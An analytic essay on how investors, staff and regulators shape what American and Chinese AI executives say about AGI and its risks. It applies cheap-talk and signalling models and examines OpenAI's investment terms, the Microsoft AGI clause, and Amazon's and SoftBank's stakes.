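# How investors, recruits and regulators shape what American and Chinese AI executives say about AGI

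## The executives, their audiences and the contrast to be explained

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds them at it. Neither has an agreed test, and executives set the threshold for each differently. Heads of large AI companies in both the United States and China say openly that they want to build AGI, and they say so to investors, researchers and officials, who can help or stop them.

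Some American executives also warn about it. Risk talk (public statements that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction) is a familiar part of how Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, presents itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that talking about the risks and asking for regulation gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry instead of the public. People tend to tell the opposite story about Chinese executives, that they keep quiet about catastrophe, supposedly because the state funds that hold shares in their companies like it that way. The difference between the two countries that both stories are meant to explain is smaller than people suggest when they say that Americans believe in AGI and the Chinese just want useful products.

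### Five kinds of message

Arguments about "AGI talk" often go wrong because the phrase covers at least five different messages.

One is promise, or what listeners stand to gain. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of world GDP. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quoted that remark in a staged debate from early 2025. Wu's bar for AGI there was a system that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities.

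The second kind is danger, or risk talk. In September 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said AI progress could go very badly in two ways (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). The two were losing control of AI and concentrating too much power (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

Some executives also give dates. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) compares this forecast with the much vaguer timelines of Chinese executives. A date can strengthen either of the first two messages, by making a promised cure more exciting or the danger of losing control more urgent.

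The fourth message is that nations are in a race. Amodei uses a version of it when he says that declining to build AI may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses another version in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language collection of what he reportedly told investors. He describes the aim of shrinking the American lead to six months and then three, with a fraction of the computing power.

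The last kind of message is about practical use, meaning what AI can do now in a factory, a hospital or a phone. The Chinese government's message about AI Plus, its programme for spreading AI through the existing economy, is almost entirely of this kind.

Speakers often mix these. Amodei's September essay moves from curing disease to losing control of AI systems within two paragraphs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds this maddening and complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with stories about AI's great potential. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman signed on November 30, 2026, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and asks for limits on superintelligence in the same few paragraphs.

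When an executive mixes promises, timelines and warnings, it is hard to tell which of them influenced investors. Suppose a company publishes an essay that promises cures, predicts when AGI will arrive and warns of disasters, and then raises a lot of money. Investors may have been attracted by the cures and the dates, and invested despite the warnings. Talking about AGI could therefore help companies raise money even if talking about its risks does not.

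### The speakers and the people they depend on

Most of the talk in question comes from a small group. On the American side:

- Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. He started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014.
- Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
- Elon Musk runs SpaceX, the rocket company, which also has an AI division.
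- Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

And on the Chinese side:

- Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose money paid for DeepSeek's early years. He almost never appears in public.
- Eddie Wu runs Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and makes the Qwen models.
- Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu, and Tang Jie is its founder.
- Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI. By his own account he chose the name because reaching AGI would be a moonshot.

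The executives do not all need the same things from the same people. Hassabis and Zuckerberg can draw on the profits of Google and Meta, so the investors they have to satisfy are ordinary stock-market shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on outside capital to grow. According to ChinaTalk, Microsoft alone had put about $14 billion into OpenAI by early 2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In China, Wu can draw on Alibaba's revenue. Moonshot depends on private investors, Zhipu has stock-market shareholders, and DeepSeek did not take outside money until 2026, with Liang himself as the largest backer.

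Chinese founders also deal with the state as a potential investor, which American founders mostly do not. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, reported after attending the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that both central and local governments want equity in start-ups. He added that firms with plans abroad often resist, because state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

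Staff are scarce in both countries, and companies recruit partly from the same pool. Tencent, another Chinese technology company, hired its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, away from OpenAI. Liang reportedly told investors that there is almost no talent gap between the countries because these are "the same people", and that keeping his team together was the one thing he could not compromise on. Executives choose what to tell investors partly with employees in mind, because employees will hear about it.

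The two groups differ most in the government permission they need. Congress, the White House and federal agencies are still working out the rules for American frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and executives can try to shape them. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal safety framework in September, Revell reported. China set rules early. Baidu, the search company, had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and license a public release. Chinese labs also need approval from both governments to buy the best American chips. After Washington relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

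### Where the two countries actually differ

Executives in both countries treat AGI as a respectable goal. "Our destination is AGI," Liang said in a 2024 interview. Yang has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Zhang says Zhipu's original purpose was to find out what AGI is, not to make money. Wu has gone further and given a speech about the road to superintelligence. Both countries also have sceptics. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that today's best systems are far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there, and Yann LeCun is a well-known doubter in America.

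Chinese counterparts to statements like the next two are harder to find. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman's post of November 30, 2026: "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." Amodei had already written in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), opens with a film scene in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it got through its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks the question suits the present situation.

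The contrast is sharpest where an American and a Chinese executive predict the same event. In May 2026 Liang spent nearly four hours in a closed meeting with prospective investors, and a transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026), two reporters at the Chinese financial newspaper *National Business Daily*, published a condensed version, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. In it Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase. Last year's step was chain-of-thought, where a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This year's step is agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The next is continual learning, where a model keeps learning as it works. After that he expects a "singularity", at which the model can do everything people can do, including researching and building its own successor. He expects robots that do housework and look after the elderly to follow later.

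Researchers call that fourth step recursive self-improvement. It was Amodei's main worry in November, when he called for a speed limit on AI development, while Liang presented it to investors as a stage on the way to the robots. None of the 52 remarks in the collection by elsewhere warns of catastrophe, and in one of them Liang says flatly that he will achieve AGI as long as his team stays stable.

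One leaked meeting is limited evidence. Feng (2026) points out in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek never confirmed the transcript was authentic, though an institution that invested in the company told 李 and 温 that it was. The published versions are selections, so an editor could have cut a passage about danger, although such a passage would have been newsworthy. The bigger problem is that a founder asking for money has little reason to bring up extinction, so Liang's silence about it is weak evidence of what he thinks, or even of what he would say elsewhere. It is much better evidence that he could pitch AGI, including self-improvement, to Chinese investors without mentioning risk at all.

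Graylin's report from Shanghai covers more companies. He found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules and largely leave the risk of losing control of AI out of their priorities, though some Chinese safety institutes are paying it more attention. He also found that people across the labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" rather than a conscious or godlike system, and see it as one long-term goal among several.

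That finding probably explains some of the difference in tone, because a machine that does human work sounds like a product rather than something that could end the world. But the definition is close to the American one. Brookings describes the American companies' goal as systems that match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks, which would also be smart enough to do most desk work. The disagreement is over what happens once someone builds such a system. Graylin is also summarising conversations at a conference, with no count of who said what, and his summary fits DeepSeek badly. Liang told his investors that AGI was the company's only main line of work, and he expects it to lead to a singularity.

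Other observers' accounts of how much Chinese executives discuss AGI can both be true, because they concern different ideas of it. Chan says executives talk openly and quite frequently about AGI as a goal. Brookings says the notion of AGI as a turning point in human history is "less discussed" in China, with Liang and Wu as exceptions. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. When China's top leaders used the term in 2023, the party newspaper *People's Daily* followed up with an article that explained it in that second sense. Counting official mentions of the Chinese term will therefore overstate interest in AGI. The executives' meaning is clearer, since Liang used the English letters and Wu specified that he meant human-level general cognitive abilities.

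The two groups also differ on timelines. Chan finds that Chinese leaders do not offer the very short timelines that American leaders do. At the May meeting, someone asked Liang when continual learning would produce a breakthrough. In the published answer, he gives no year but says that the whole world is working on the problem and that many methods exist. A senior researcher at DeepSeek did warn in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years. Chan calls that warning rare, and it is not risk talk in the sense used here because it concerned jobs.

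The contrast is not clear-cut on either side. Tang Jie has said that Zhipu does research on "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI under control once it is smarter than its makers, so the subject is not taboo for Chinese founders. On the American side, most of the strong language of autumn 2026 came from two men. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down, but three executives are too few to represent the industry. Nor do these three simply predict disaster. Amodei rejects the idea that it is inevitable, and in November he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on choices that developers and governments make. Some of the contrast could also be due to timing, because the American statements date mostly from September to November 2026, after what Amodei describes as a drastic speeding-up of AI over the summer, while the best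 Chinese evidence comes from May and July.

American and Chinese leaders still differ in one of the five kinds of message, and over dates. Leaders in both countries promise AGI, but several prominent Americans also say in public that it could go catastrophically wrong, which their Chinese counterparts seldom do.

Investors, recruits and officials are possible drivers of that difference, meaning audiences whose rewards and punishments change what executives say in public. Calling them drivers does not accuse executives of lying. An executive who sincerely believes in both the cures and the dangers still has to decide which to mention first, and can reasonably choose differently for shareholders than for a Senate committee. Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei's proposal, thinks that a race for market share and investor cash is a recipe for the worst outcomes, though he allows that Amodei's concern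 may be genuine (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026), but the company would face that pressure even if he is sincere.

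## How an audience can change a message, and how to tell

Suppose a chief executive talks about AGI, investors like what they hear, and her company raises a billion dollars. She may have said what the investors wanted to hear, but that is only one of at least three possible explanations.

The obvious way an audience can change a message is through tailoring, where one speaker adjusts the message to suit the audience. For example, an executive guesses how much money each version of her pitch would raise and gives the version she expects to raise the most. When she faces a Senate committee a week later, she repeats the calculation and gives a different version.

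Selection happens when an audience backs speakers who already believe the message it likes. Suppose ten founders with different, sincere views about AGI pitch to the same investors. The investors fund the three they agree with, and the other seven return to their old jobs. Anyone who then interviews the heads of AI companies will hear the view the investors prefer from all of them, even though no founder changed their mind. The executives can all be honest, and their views can still be a badly skewed sample of what people who know about AI think.

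The last way an audience can change a message is to reward or punish the speaker afterwards. An executive says something without much thought for who is listening, the share price falls or an official rings to complain, and she drops the subject. Her competitors notice and drop it too. After a few rounds this becomes tailoring, because everyone knows the consequences in advance. A punishment that ruins the company has the same effect as selection. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012) draws a similar distinction between voters who select good politicians and voters who punish poor performance.

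Tailoring and selection are hard to tell apart because both produce a match between the money and the message. Researchers who study political donations have the same problem, since politicians tend to vote the way their donors like. Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, addressed this by studying politicians who were about to stop needing donors. They followed 661 members of the US House of Representatives who served at least two terms between 1977 and 1990. Retiring members lost most of their donations in their last term; those who had received money from labour groups got 84% less of it. If donors had been buying votes, the retirees' voting should have moved away from the donors' preferences. With a few small exceptions it didn't, so Bronars and Lott concluded that donors mostly support people who already agree with them. Ansolabehere (2002)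 found that only one in four earlier studies supported the popular view that donations buy votes.

This is a reason to take selection seriously. But an executive can change a speech more easily than a politician can change a voting record, so the method applies to executives better than the finding does.

### When costless talk is worth listening to

Economists define cheap talk as a statement the speaker can make without penalty, whether it is true or false. Such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a firm with one demanding job and one easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she will describe her ability truthfully and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim to be talented. Farrell and Rabin advise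 listeners to ask why the speaker would want them to believe a claim. An AI lab looking for money resembles Sally in the second case, since even a lab with mediocre technology wants investors to think its technology is excellent.

A speaker's and a listener's interests often overlap only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose a lab's technology has a true score from 0 to 100, and investors initially think every score is equally likely. The lab wants them to believe a score as close as possible to 10 points above the truth, perhaps because a bigger exaggeration would lead to targets it can't meet. Exact claims fail because investors would subtract 10 points and the lab would add another 10 to compensate.

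Investors can still learn something from two vague claims, though. Suppose labs scoring under 30 call their technology "modest" and labs scoring over 30 call it "strong". Investors who hear "modest" then assume the average of that range, 15, and investors who hear "strong" assume 65. A lab with a true score of 20 would like investors to believe its score is 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the lab calls its technology "modest". If labs wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, investors would learn nothing even from these two claims.

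An executive may say that AGI is "a few years away" because nobody would believe a precise date from someone in her position. Her vague statement may still contain some information.

### Paying to be believed

A speaker who can't convince an audience with talk alone can do something costly. The standard account of such signals is *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, an employer can't tell workers who are worth 1 to him from workers who are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the education, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. More productive workers will, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught them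 nothing useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would work.

The signal works because its cost differs between the two groups. If education cost everyone the same, the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was. People tend to forget this when they cite how much money a safety measure cost an AI lab. Postponing a training run is good evidence of sincere worry only if a lab that wasn't worried would have found the delay too expensive. That is plausible if the lab could have started the run at once, but much less so if it was still waiting for chips.

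*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on greenwashing, makes a similar distinction. It counts rebuilding an industrial process as a costly signal and publishing a net-zero pledge as cheap talk. But a pledge can become costly later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a pledge as credible if backing down would bring political, reputational or financial harm. Well-known executives have reputations to lose, and Spence treats reputation as an alternative to signalling costs for people prominent in their market. Reputation is a fairly weak restraint on claims about AGI, though, because without an agreed test an executive can usually argue that her prediction came true.

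### Investors and regulators listening together

A claim that costs nothing to make can still get the speaker into trouble with a second audience. For example, a lab might be deciding whether to claim that its AI is very powerful. If it does, investors give it funding worth 10, whether or not the claim is true. A regulator also hears the claim and imposes rules that cost the lab 6 if the claim is true and 13 if it is false. The false claim costs more because a lab with weak AI has few customers to help pay for meeting rules meant for powerful systems. If the lab calls its AI ordinary, it gets no funding and faces no regulatory costs.

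| What the lab gains by claiming "very powerful" | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| From investors | +10 | +10 |
| From the regulator | −6 | −13 |
| In total, if only investors hear | +10 | +10 |
| In total, if both hear | +4 | −3 |

In private meetings, every lab tells investors that its AI is powerful and tells the regulator that its AI is ordinary, so neither audience learns anything. Only a lab with powerful AI gains from publicly claiming to have it, so both audiences can believe a public claim.

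In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when this happens. Let v₁ be what the lab gains from investors by telling the truth rather than lying when its AI is powerful, and v₂ the same when its AI is ordinary. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains from the regulator. Here v₁ is 10 and v₂ is −10, because a lab that admits its AI is ordinary gives up the investors' money, while w₁ is −6 and w₂ is 13.

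- Honest private talk with investors requires v₁ and v₂ both to be positive.
- Honest private talk with the regulator requires w₁ and w₂ both to be positive.
- Honest public talk requires only that v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are not negative. In the example they are 4 and 3.

Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline: the lab is tempted to lie to each audience, but in opposite directions.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If regulation cost 6 whether or not the claim was true, every lab would make the claim in public, and listeners would again learn nothing from it. If regulation cost 12 when the claim was true, no lab would make it. If the regulator did nothing regardless of what he heard, investors would be the only audience that mattered. And if the rules helped the lab, say by keeping out smaller rivals, the lab would have another reason to make the claim, true or not.

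People who accuse a lab of seeking regulatory capture have that last possibility in mind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argues instead that talk of extinction would be a risky strategy for AI companies because it would probably bring more regulation. The two sides disagree about whether the regulator's row in the table is negative, which one can check against what happened in Washington.

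People are sometimes more truthful in private than in public. Farrell and Gibbons note that someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less honest if the subject is going to read it. Similarly, a lab might describe a dangerous failure frankly to a regulator but keep quiet about it in front of shareholders. Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker with reason to be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together, but their model has only two possible states of the world. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three and found cases where talk was credible in private but not in public.

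People respond to these incentives, at least in a laboratory. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play such games for money. In the mutual-discipline game, senders who spoke to each listener alone told the truth 43% of the time to one and 63% to the other. A rate of 50% would be uninformative. When both listened, senders told the truth 94% of the time. Listeners did less well, believing over 80% of the private messages in those games. In another game, the presence of a second listener kept the sender truthful 92% of the time, yet the listener whose interests clashed with the sender's believed only 17% of the messages. She seems to have considered her own conflict with the sender but forgotten the other listener. Real investors could make either mistake, so their belief in an executive is poor evidence that they had reason for it.

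A lab can also stay vague. If investors will fund it and the regulator will leave it alone unless they are given a reason not to, a lab that says nothing clear keeps the 10 and loses nothing, whereas an honest public claim would get it only 4. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker in this position may prefer to reveal nothing, which makes silence about AGI or its dangers hard to interpret.

### When the investor and the regulator belong to one state

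Farrell and Gibbons assume that the two audiences decide separately and that neither is affected by what the other does. This is reasonable for an American venture fund and a federal agency, but less so in China, where the investor may be a government fund.

One effect is that the lab may be unable to pitch to the fund in confidence. If the fund passes on what it hears to the regulator, the claim brings +4 or −3 even when the lab makes it in a private meeting. A Chinese founder's private pitch to a state fund could then be more believable than an American founder's private pitch to a venture fund.

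This works only if the regulator still makes the lab pay. A state that owns part of a lab loses money by regulating it, so it might regulate it lightly. If the rules cost the lab 4 whether its claim is true or false, the claim brings +6 either way, so every lab makes it and officials learn nothing. Officials might instead fear powerful AI they don't control, and both withhold the money and impose the rules. Then no lab makes the claim, and a founder's silence is no evidence of what he believes.

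"The state" is also made up of many offices. A city fund may want a local company to succeed, while a national regulator may want to avoid scandals. If they share neither information nor goals, they are closer to two audiences than to one.

### Five tests

Tailoring and selection should leave different evidence behind.

| Test | If executives tailor | If audiences select |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same executive's message vary by audience? | Yes | No |
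| Does it vary by funding date? | It shifts before a funding round and shifts back afterwards | It stays the same, and money goes to people who were already saying it |
| Do private and public records differ? | Often | Rarely |
| Do companies with the same incentive say the same thing? | Yes | Those that got the money do, and those that investors turned down don't |
| Does the speaker pay for the message? | She drops it when it becomes expensive | She keeps saying it |

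If an audience changes what executives say by rewarding or punishing them for earlier statements, the change should follow a particular event, such as a fall in the share price or a reprimand from an official.

All five tests can mislead. People write differently in a letter to shareholders than in testimony to Congress, whatever they believe. For this reason, *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which compares Altman's and Amodei's visions of AGI, uses only essays written for the general public. A change of emphasis is also weak evidence of tailoring. Giving investors one date for AGI and senators another would be much stronger evidence.

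Funding dates matter because companies talk more when they are about to sell shares. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, found that companies disclosed far more from six months before a share offering, especially where they had most discretion over what to disclose. The increase tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling. The law also affects what companies say before an offering. They said significantly more after American regulators relaxed the limits in 2005, according to Shroff, Sun and colleagues, in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*. An executive who goes quiet before a listing may just be following her lawyers' advice. If a lab raises money every few months, almost everything its executives say comes shortly before a funding round.

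Private records, such as OpenAI's internal emails, are useful because they weren't meant for the public. But the writer or speaker may still have wanted the audience's money or labour, as in Liang's leaked meeting, which was also a sales pitch.

Comparing companies tests whether an incentive is strong enough to explain a message. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of the world's 1,000 largest companies, an estimated 62% publicly acknowledge no AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI acknowledge the most. More companies might talk about risk if it were an easy way to attract investors. But companies that build general-purpose AI also have more risks to acknowledge, so the fair comparison is between labs that do similar work and need similar amounts of outside money.

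Statements in legal documents can also be judged by what a company risks in making them. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus, such as the one Anthropic published before its listing, risks being sued. But companies also protect themselves by listing anything that might go wrong, so some warnings carry little risk for them. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of American annual reports, found that companies mostly describe AI risks in general or hypothetical terms. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) treats a sentence as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in any other company's report. A specific admission that could put off customers is better evidence of what a company thinks.

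### Useful statements can be sincere and true

A statement can benefit its speaker and still be sincere and true. The lab that truthfully claims in public to have powerful AI earns 4 by doing so. Under selection, executives also profit from saying what they already believed.

People who tailor a message to an audience can come to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe in the side they had to argue, including its factual claims. The effect persisted after they had spent an hour hearing arguments from both sides, and when the reward for accurate beliefs was ten times larger. An executive who has pitched AGI to investors for ten years may well believe what she says, even if she didn't at the start. If so, she isn't lying, but her sincerity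 is not evidence that she is right, because debaters on opposite sides of the same motion also persuaded themselves.

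## What American venture, corporate and Gulf investors pay for

An AI lab that loses billions of dollars a year has no profits for investors to value, so the price they will pay depends on what they think it might become. Take an invented lab. Investors see a 95% chance that it turns into an ordinary successful company worth $100 billion, and a 5% chance that it builds AGI and is worth $10 trillion. Its expected value is

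0.95 × $100 billion + 0.05 × $10 trillion = $595 billion.

The AGI outcome contributes $500 billion of this, although investors think it very unlikely. Suppose the chief executive gives a good talk and they raise their estimate of its probability by one percentage point, to 6%. The lab is then worth $694 billion, an increase of $99 billion. To add the same amount without mentioning AGI, she would have to convince them that the ordinary company would be worth twice as much. To raise $30 billion, the lab can now sell 4.3% of itself instead of 5.0%.

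Nobody can measure the difference between a 5% and a 6% chance of AGI. A bad sales forecast shows up in the accounts within a year, but it can take a decade to show that a forecast of AGI was wrong. Large losses are also easy to defend. If AGI is worth about $10 trillion, raising the chance of it by a fifth of a percentage point is worth about $20 billion, which would justify spending another $10 billion on chips. A venture fund can accept a 95% chance of failure because it can't lose more than it invested and expects most of its companies to disappoint.

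The $10 trillion is as uncertain as the 5%, because it assumes that shareholders keep what AGI earns. If competitors and governments took half, the extra percentage point would add $49 billion. But investors can doubt the numbers a great deal and still accept the general reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, calls a projection that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion deeply silly, but still thinks that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion.

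### OpenAI's cap on returns

In March 2019, OpenAI set investment terms that accounted for the possibility of building AGI. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a for-profit arm under its nonprofit parent. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could make up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. OpenAI thought the excess would be "orders of magnitude" larger than what it owed investors and staff. It hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI before working out how to make money in the long term.

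Investors also signed papers, marked with a large purple box, accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid a race that would crowd out safety, even if its investors got nothing. It later warned investors in the for-profit arm that it might never make a profit. It added that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

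A warning that the company may succeed so completely that money stops mattering is also an advertisement, though it looks like a bad sales pitch. Altman made the attraction explicit when he said OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach. According to Mowshowitz, Altman added that it was not okay for one group of investors to have this.

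A cap on investors' returns takes away most of what a lab gains by making them more optimistic about AGI. If the investors in the invented lab could receive at most $1 trillion between them, the lab would be worth $145 billion to them, and the extra percentage point in their estimate of the chance of AGI would add only $9 billion.

OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits in October 2025. In a letter to employees that May, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". He added that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Investors had also pushed for the change. Half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on a restructuring that lifted the cap. OpenAI's *Our structure*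 sets out the new terms, under which every shareholder owns ordinary stock. The nonprofit holds 26%, with a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

SoftBank's insistence on this doesn't show that it expected AGI, though it may have. A later investor with a low cap could reach that cap even if OpenAI only became a company like Google.

OpenAI's announcement of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 does not contain the term "AGI". OpenAI (2026) wrote instead about 900 million weekly users, revenue of $2 billion a month and plans for a "superapp". This is not what we would expect if larger rewards led labs to talk more about AGI, because the cap was already gone. But one press release can't show whether they do, especially as outsiders haven't seen what OpenAI told investors in private.

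### The clause that ended at AGI

Unlike other investors, Microsoft for years stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from July 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

Both companies then needed to know what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition open to dispute. According to documents that The Information, a technology news site, reported on in 2024, the companies had agreed on a more measurable definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. That definition suits investors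 but is strange for anyone else. A company could earn $100 billion from a very popular product that can't do most jobs, or it could build a machine that can do most jobs and earn little because competitors have one too.

While the clause was in force, an announcement of AGI would have moved valuable rights from Microsoft to OpenAI, so Microsoft had good reason to dispute a premature one. The October 2025 revision reflects this by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end when the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

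The companies removed the remaining link six months later, in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder, an AI news site, concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

Microsoft may have wanted a fixed date simply because it is easier to plan around than an argument about AGI. Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI after the October restructuring, a stake that would gain value if AGI made OpenAI richer, so the change doesn't show that it had lost faith in AGI. But Microsoft had the strongest contractual reason of any party to challenge a false AGI announcement, and the change removed that reason. Under the published terms, what OpenAI owes Microsoft no longer depends on whether Altman declares that OpenAI has built AGI.

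Amazon may have agreed to pay OpenAI more if it reaches AGI. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the other $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found in the filings that Amazon would have five business days to pay once OpenAI reached a certain milestone, but the companies had redacted the milestone.

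Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that the deal had no AGI clause. But his statement is also consistent with a clause that requires Amazon to pay when AGI is reached, since that wouldn't end the deal. Either way, Amazon doesn't have to believe in AGI to find the terms acceptable, because a listing would also trigger the payment and the commitment expires at the end of 2028.

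### SoftBank's bet on superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, talks about superintelligence more freely than most of the executives he funds. In June 2025 he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to be the biggest platform provider for artificial superintelligence (ASI) within ten years, and compared this with the "winner takes all" position of companies like Google. BusinessWorld's *SoftBank aims to become leading ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* notes that he has previously defined ASI as 10,000 times as capable as humans, a much higher threshold than most people use.

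A year later, Son (2026) gave shareholders a fuller argument in *CEO Message*. He thinks ASI requires AI models, chips, data centres and robots. He compares these to the four corners of an Othello board, which can turn the game in favour of whoever holds them. SoftBank controls the chip designer Arm, is developing data centres, has invested in robotics companies and relies on OpenAI for models. Son is therefore counting on OpenAI both to earn profits and to make the rest of his holdings more valuable.

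By Son's count, SoftBank's holdings were worth ¥74 trillion after debt in June 2026, twice the company's stock market value of ¥37 trillion. He wants the holdings to reach ¥1,000 trillion by 2042, which would require growth of about 18% a year. His figures imply growth of about 22% a year over the previous 16 years, when the holdings were much smaller. He says SoftBank can't reach the target with only the investments that people can already see.

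The OpenAI stake is a large part of this bet. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts its total commitment at $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company. The latest $30 billion is to come initially from bridge loans and other borrowing. In May 2026 SoftBank reported quarterly profit of ¥1.83 trillion, which Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) attributes to OpenAI's rising valuation. Son hears AGI talk as an investor and also talks about AGI to his own shareholders. If he owned 13% of the invented lab, each percentage point of belief in AGI would add $13 billion to the paper value of his stake.

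Son dates his interest to 2010, five years before OpenAI existed, when he published a vision of computers that would learn and think for themselves. That is his own account, written with hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI attracted an investor who already believed in the idea rather than talking him into it. The announcement of the $30 billion investment also suggests this. In it, Son says the investment will advance "our own ASI strategy", while Altman talks about infrastructure, research and products.

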